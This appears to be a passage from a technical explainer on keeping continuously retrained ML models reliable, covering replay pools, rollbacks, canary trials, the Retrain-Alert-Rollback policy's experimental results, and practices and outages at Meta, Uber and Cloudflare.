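A compromise is to keep some older examples as well. Lim, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Lodestar*, describe a router that sends each request for a large language model to one of several machines. A small neural network predicts how soon each machine would start its answer, and the router picks the fastest. The network retrains after every 1,000 new requests on two pools of data:

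- **The recent pool** holds the latest 5,000 examples.
- **The replay pool** holds up to 5,000 older examples. When an example leaves the recent pool, a selection rule keeps it if it differs enough from those already in the replay pool. The rule compares the network's internal values for each example, weighted by the size of its prediction error.

Lim and colleagues tested this on traffic in which the share of text that requests had in common jumped from 5% to 50%. Training on only the recent pool made the average wait for an answer to start 2.39 times as long as training on both pools. Training on all past data made it 1.21 times as long, and training time kept growing.

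Older examples help most when they cover different inputs from the recent ones. If the same people now click 3% of the same adverts instead of 2%, an equal mix of old and new examples gives a prediction of 2.5%, which is too low. The mix also halves the effect of contamination in the recent data, but it can keep contaminated examples in training for longer. Lodestar's selection rule is more likely to pick examples with large errors, so in a click model it could keep false clicks in the replay pool long after they had left the recent pool. This risk is lower for the router because its outcomes are waiting times that its own software measures.

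### Saved versions and trial releases

To roll back, an operator needs a version of the model saved before the fault began. It should include the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights, since one outlier can distort Adam's step sizes for thousands of updates. The operator also has to remove the bad batches from the training queue, or the restored model will train on them again.

A rollback also discards what the model learned correctly. If the fault began six hours ago, the restored version doesn't reflect real changes since then and has no trained embedding rows for adverts that started in that time. The operator can recover some of this learning by retraining the restored version on the batches from those hours that pass a check.

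A trial release, which engineers call a canary deployment, reduces the need for rollbacks. The service sends a small share of traffic to the new model and the rest to the old one, then compares the results. If the new model does worse, only a small share of users has received its predictions.

Small errors take a long time to show up in a trial. Suppose a bad batch has pushed a model's average predicted click rate to 2.24% when the actual rate is 2%. The gap reaches three standard errors after about 30,600 showings. If each ten-minute batch has 10,000 showings and the trial gets 5% of them, the trial lasts about ten hours, during which the trainer produces some 60 newer versions.

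Like held-out data, trial traffic may contain the same contamination as the training data. If bots raise the logged click rate to 4.4% throughout the trial, an old model that correctly predicts 2% for people has an average log loss of 0.191. A new model that has learned to predict 4.4% has a lower loss, 0.180, and so appears better. The trial can therefore lead the operator to choose the worse model, unless the operator scores both versions on audited traffic or more reliable outcomes such as purchases.

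### The three gates of Retrain-Alert-Rollback

Sadeghian and colleagues combined these responses in a set of rules called Retrain-Alert-Rollback (RAR). It manages a model that stays fixed between retrains, which is simpler than a model with an update every ten minutes. RAR retrains only when three conditions, or gates, hold together:

1. **Drift.** A drift detector has raised an alarm and estimated when the change began.
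2. **Outcomes.** At least 70% of the planned training window has known outcomes. The default window is the first 2,700 examples after the estimated start of the change, so RAR needs 1,890 of them.
3. **Damage.** The model's accuracy has fallen by at least five percentage points.

RAR measures the fall in accuracy by comparing accuracy on the latest 500 examples whose outcomes are known with accuracy on 1,000 examples from before the change. It leaves a gap of 200 examples before the estimated start of the change, because detectors often date a change too late. Without the gap, some of the "before" examples would come from after the change, and the fall in accuracy would look too small. On a stream with a sudden change, the gap cut the error in the estimate of accuracy before the change from 8.1 percentage points to 0.3. But it made the estimate worse on a stream with a gradual change, and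 on one with recurring changes an error of 31 points remained, far larger than the five-point threshold.

If the detector raises an alarm but the outcomes gate or the damage gate fails, RAR issues an alert and keeps the old model in service. People can then investigate, and RAR temporarily becomes more sensitive to further signs of trouble. It can still retrain later if the missing outcomes arrive while the alarm is still active.

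### Keeping corrupted inputs out of the detector

A separate filter checks the inputs of every example without waiting for outcomes. It looks for features whose average or variance is more than three standard deviations from normal, for too many missing values, and for values that have stopped changing. It also measures how much each feature usually changes from one example to the next, because a fault that shuffled the hours in a log would make them jump from morning to midnight without changing their average or spread.

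The model still makes predictions for examples that fail these checks, but RAR keeps those examples out of the drift detector's memory. Otherwise, errors caused by the faulty inputs would fill the detector's window and set off false alarms even after a rollback. Resetting the detector wouldn't help while the fault continued, because corrupted examples would fill the window again. The filter also updates its record of normal inputs only from examples that pass, so a long fault can't gradually change which inputs it treats as normal.

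Like other input checks, the filter misses bots with ordinary inputs, so their clicks would still reach the detector.

### The trial and the causes of rollback

Every retrained model goes through a two-stage trial. In the first stage, RAR sends the new model one example in five until it has 300 with known outcomes. In the second, the new model handles every example until 600 more outcomes arrive, while the old model makes predictions in the background for comparison.

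RAR rolls back during either stage for any of these reasons:

- **R1, a worse model.** The new model's accuracy is below the old model's by more than a set margin.
- **R2, corrupted data.** The filter has found corruption in a sustained run of examples, so accuracy measured on them means little.
- **R3, no skill.** The new model does worse than always guessing the most common outcome.

It also rolls back if outcomes stop arriving, or if the new model gives the same answer for every input and often disagrees with an old model whose answers still vary. R3 would need a different measure for clicks, because always guessing "no click" is 98% accurate when the click rate is 2%.

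A model that avoids rollback must still show some evidence of improvement. At the end of the second stage, RAR counts the examples that only one of the two models got right and calculates

z = (new model's wins − old model's wins) / √(all such examples)

The new model replaces the old one if z is at least 1. With 34 wins to 26, z is 1.03 and the new model passes. With 33 to 27, z is 0.77 and RAR keeps the old one. The test is lenient, since an equally good model would pass about 16% of the time.

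A trial can also miss useful improvements. If one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of examples, a trial with 600 outcomes has an 80% chance of detecting a 2.4-percentage-point improvement in accuracy. Detecting a one-point improvement with the same reliability would take about 3,400 outcomes.

### Two kinds of hold

After a rollback, RAR blocks retraining to avoid repeating the same failure. If the cause was corrupted data (R2), RAR applies a hard hold, during which no retraining is allowed. The hard hold lasts up to 5,000 examples but ends as soon as the filter has classed 200 examples in a row as clean. For other causes, RAR applies a soft hold of 1,500 examples, which it can end early if accuracy collapses, the inputs are clean and enough outcomes are available.

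With a single fixed hold, RAR could retrain again while the inputs were still corrupted if the hold were too short, or miss a real change soon after the fault if it were too long.

The first experiment on this question was inconclusive because neither version of RAR was on hold when the real change arrived. Sadeghian and colleagues then built a stream with 2,266 corrupted examples, 500 clean ones and a real change. A fixed hold of 5,000 examples blocked retraining through the change in all 30 runs. The hard hold ended 146 examples before the change, and its overall accuracy was 4.5 percentage points higher than the fixed hold's. The size of this gain depends on the stream's timing, since both versions would still have been on hold if the change had come 200 examples earlier.

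### Results on thirteen streams

The main experiment used eight public data streams and five made by adding drift or corruption to public data. The score, net utility, was the number of correct predictions minus the costs of responding. Sadeghian and colleagues measured the cost of a retrain in wrong predictions, and charged 5% of that cost for an alert and 20% for a rollback. The six baselines were:

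- never responding
- retraining every 2,700 examples
- retraining at every detector alarm
- retraining at every alarm, with RAR's two-stage trial
- issuing alerts but never retraining
- retraining after an alarm only if the expected gain exceeds the cost

None of the first five baselines, whose rules ignore retraining cost, had an average rank significantly different from RAR's. This is weak evidence that the policies perform equally well, because with only 13 streams, average ranks had to differ by 2.09 places to be significant. When one retrain counted the same as one wrong prediction, scheduled retraining had an average rank of 1.77 and RAR 3.65. At that setting, either scheduled retraining or retraining at every alarm had the best average utility, or tied for it, on every stream.

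Removing the trial from RAR, at the same cost, raised utility on 11 of 13 streams and lowered it on one. On two streams based on forest-cover data, RAR retrained about 60 times per run with the trial and 99 times without it, and the extra retrains raised utility. Removing the trial also removed every rollback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the trial from the effect of rollbacks.

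RAR did better when retraining was expensive. On four streams, it beat never responding, scheduled retraining and alarm-triggered retraining over a range of retraining costs. Depending on the stream, the range began where a retrain cost as much as 41 to 237 wrong predictions and ended at 961 to 1,984. If a wrong prediction loses a tenth of a cent, the lower limits equal 4 to 24 cents of computing per retrain, so real systems could plausibly fall within these ranges. But the four streams come from only two underlying data sets. The sixth baseline, which takes retraining cost into account, also beat RAR on 10 of 13 streams when a retrain cost ten wrong predictions or fewer, and on seven when it cost 1,000.

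Five streams had an added change or fault. Before it occurred, RAR retrained between one-eighth and one-third as often as alarm-triggered retraining did. Some of those early retrains may have been useful, because the original data already contained drift.

### The test with subtle corruption

Rollback should help most when corrupted data get past the filter. To test this, Sadeghian and colleagues changed the units of some values in a stream of airline data and removed a few others. They kept both changes small so that the filter would miss them, and it caught only 0.5% of the corrupted examples. The table shows average net utility on the corrupted data and on the original data, counting each retrain as equivalent to one wrong prediction.

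| Policy | Subtle corruption | Original data |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain at every alarm | 327,337 | 330,968 |
| Retrain on a schedule | 324,879 | 324,869 |
| Retrain at every alarm, with the trial | 319,573 | 321,438 |
| RAR | 301,518 | 302,233 |
| Never respond | 291,741 | 289,503 |
| Alerts only | 291,721 | 289,483 |

RAR rolled back an average of 9.3 times per run but finished 25,819 behind alarm-triggered retraining. Most of this gap had little to do with corruption, since RAR was 28,735 behind on the original data (last column). Its gates held back useful retrains, and its new models trained on fewer examples than the baselines' models.

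The corruption changed no policy's score by much more than 1%, so the test provides little evidence about how well rollback limits serious damage. The fault also continued to the end of the stream, so a model retrained on the altered values kept receiving them, and fitting the corruption could help.

A temporary fault is a fairer test of rollback. On a stream with a temporary fault followed by a real change, RAR scored 31,300, slightly better than alarm-triggered retraining (31,093) but worse than scheduled retraining (31,687).

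### When the next change comes too soon

RAR waits for outcomes three times in each adaptation cycle. In the experiments, each outcome arrived 800 examples late, and the first trial stage had to run for 1,500 examples for the new model to receive the 300 it needed.

| Step | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Collect outcomes and retrain | 800 + 1,890 = 2,690 |
| First trial stage | 800 + 1,500 = 2,300 |
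| Second trial stage | 800 + 600 = 1,400 |
| Whole cycle | 6,390 |

The cycle takes even longer if the detector needs more than 2,690 examples to signal a change. If another change occurs before the cycle ends, RAR finishes testing a model built for conditions that no longer exist.

The results mostly fit this explanation. On a stream of insect-sensor data with sudden changes at least 25,497 examples apart, RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining by 2,769. On a weather stream that changed every 2,253 examples, it did slightly worse than never responding to changes. RAR clearly won on two of the three streams with enough time between changes and on none of the four with too little, but one of the two wins became a loss when Sadeghian and colleagues used a different type of model.

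Such a cycle would be impractical for many advertising systems because their outcomes arrive slowly. If purchase labels arrive two days late, as they do at Amazon, the three waits alone would take six days.

### What companies do

Companies that update models continuously use faster checks before releasing a new version. Meta (2024) tests every new snapshot of its advertising models on held-out data. The test covers more than 90% of its ad-ranking models, and Meta credits it with reducing snapshot corruption by 74% over two years without slowing updates. Meta doesn't explain how it counts corruption or how many good snapshots the test rejects. Separate systems monitor the training data for abnormal changes and keep the models from learning them.

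At Uber, more than 75% of critical online uses include shadow testing, in which a new model makes predictions on live inputs without affecting users. A model that passes then serves a small share of traffic, and the system automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use cross set limits. Response times and processor use wouldn't reveal that a model has learned from false clicks, because it can run as fast as a good one.

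Engineers also need to find out why a version failed, because restoring an older snapshot helps immediately, but the old model gets worse with age. In its description of HawkEye, a debugging tool, Meta (2023) explains how staff match a fall in a product's performance to the times when new snapshots went live.

An outage at Cloudflare (2025) shows how confusing a fault can be when updates arrive every few minutes. Its bot-detection model depends on a file that lists its input features. A database query regenerated this file every five minutes. On November 18, 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicate rows. The file normally listed about 60 features, but the faulty version exceeded the software's limit of 200, and servers that loaded it failed.

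Engineers were updating the database gradually, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network recovered and failed again, and the team at first suspected an attack. Errors began at 11:28, but the team did not stop the production of new files until 14:24. By 14:30, they had restored an earlier good file across the network and most services were working. The team had to stop the updates first because the next bad file would have replaced the good one within minutes.

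Some customers were on older software that kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Those who blocked bots by score turned away many real visitors. A recommender that used the same scores to clean its training data would have deleted genuine events.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the file reached the whole network within seconds, without the staged release and automatic rollback the company already used for software. Cloudflare planned to add both for configuration changes, along with safe defaults for when a file is unusable. Lodestar similarly switches to a hand-written rule when inputs fall outside the range of its training data. In 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the work that would have prevented the outage.

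A staged release can quickly catch a file that makes servers fail as soon as they load it. With a click model trained on bot clicks, each stage would have to last until reliable outcomes arrived.
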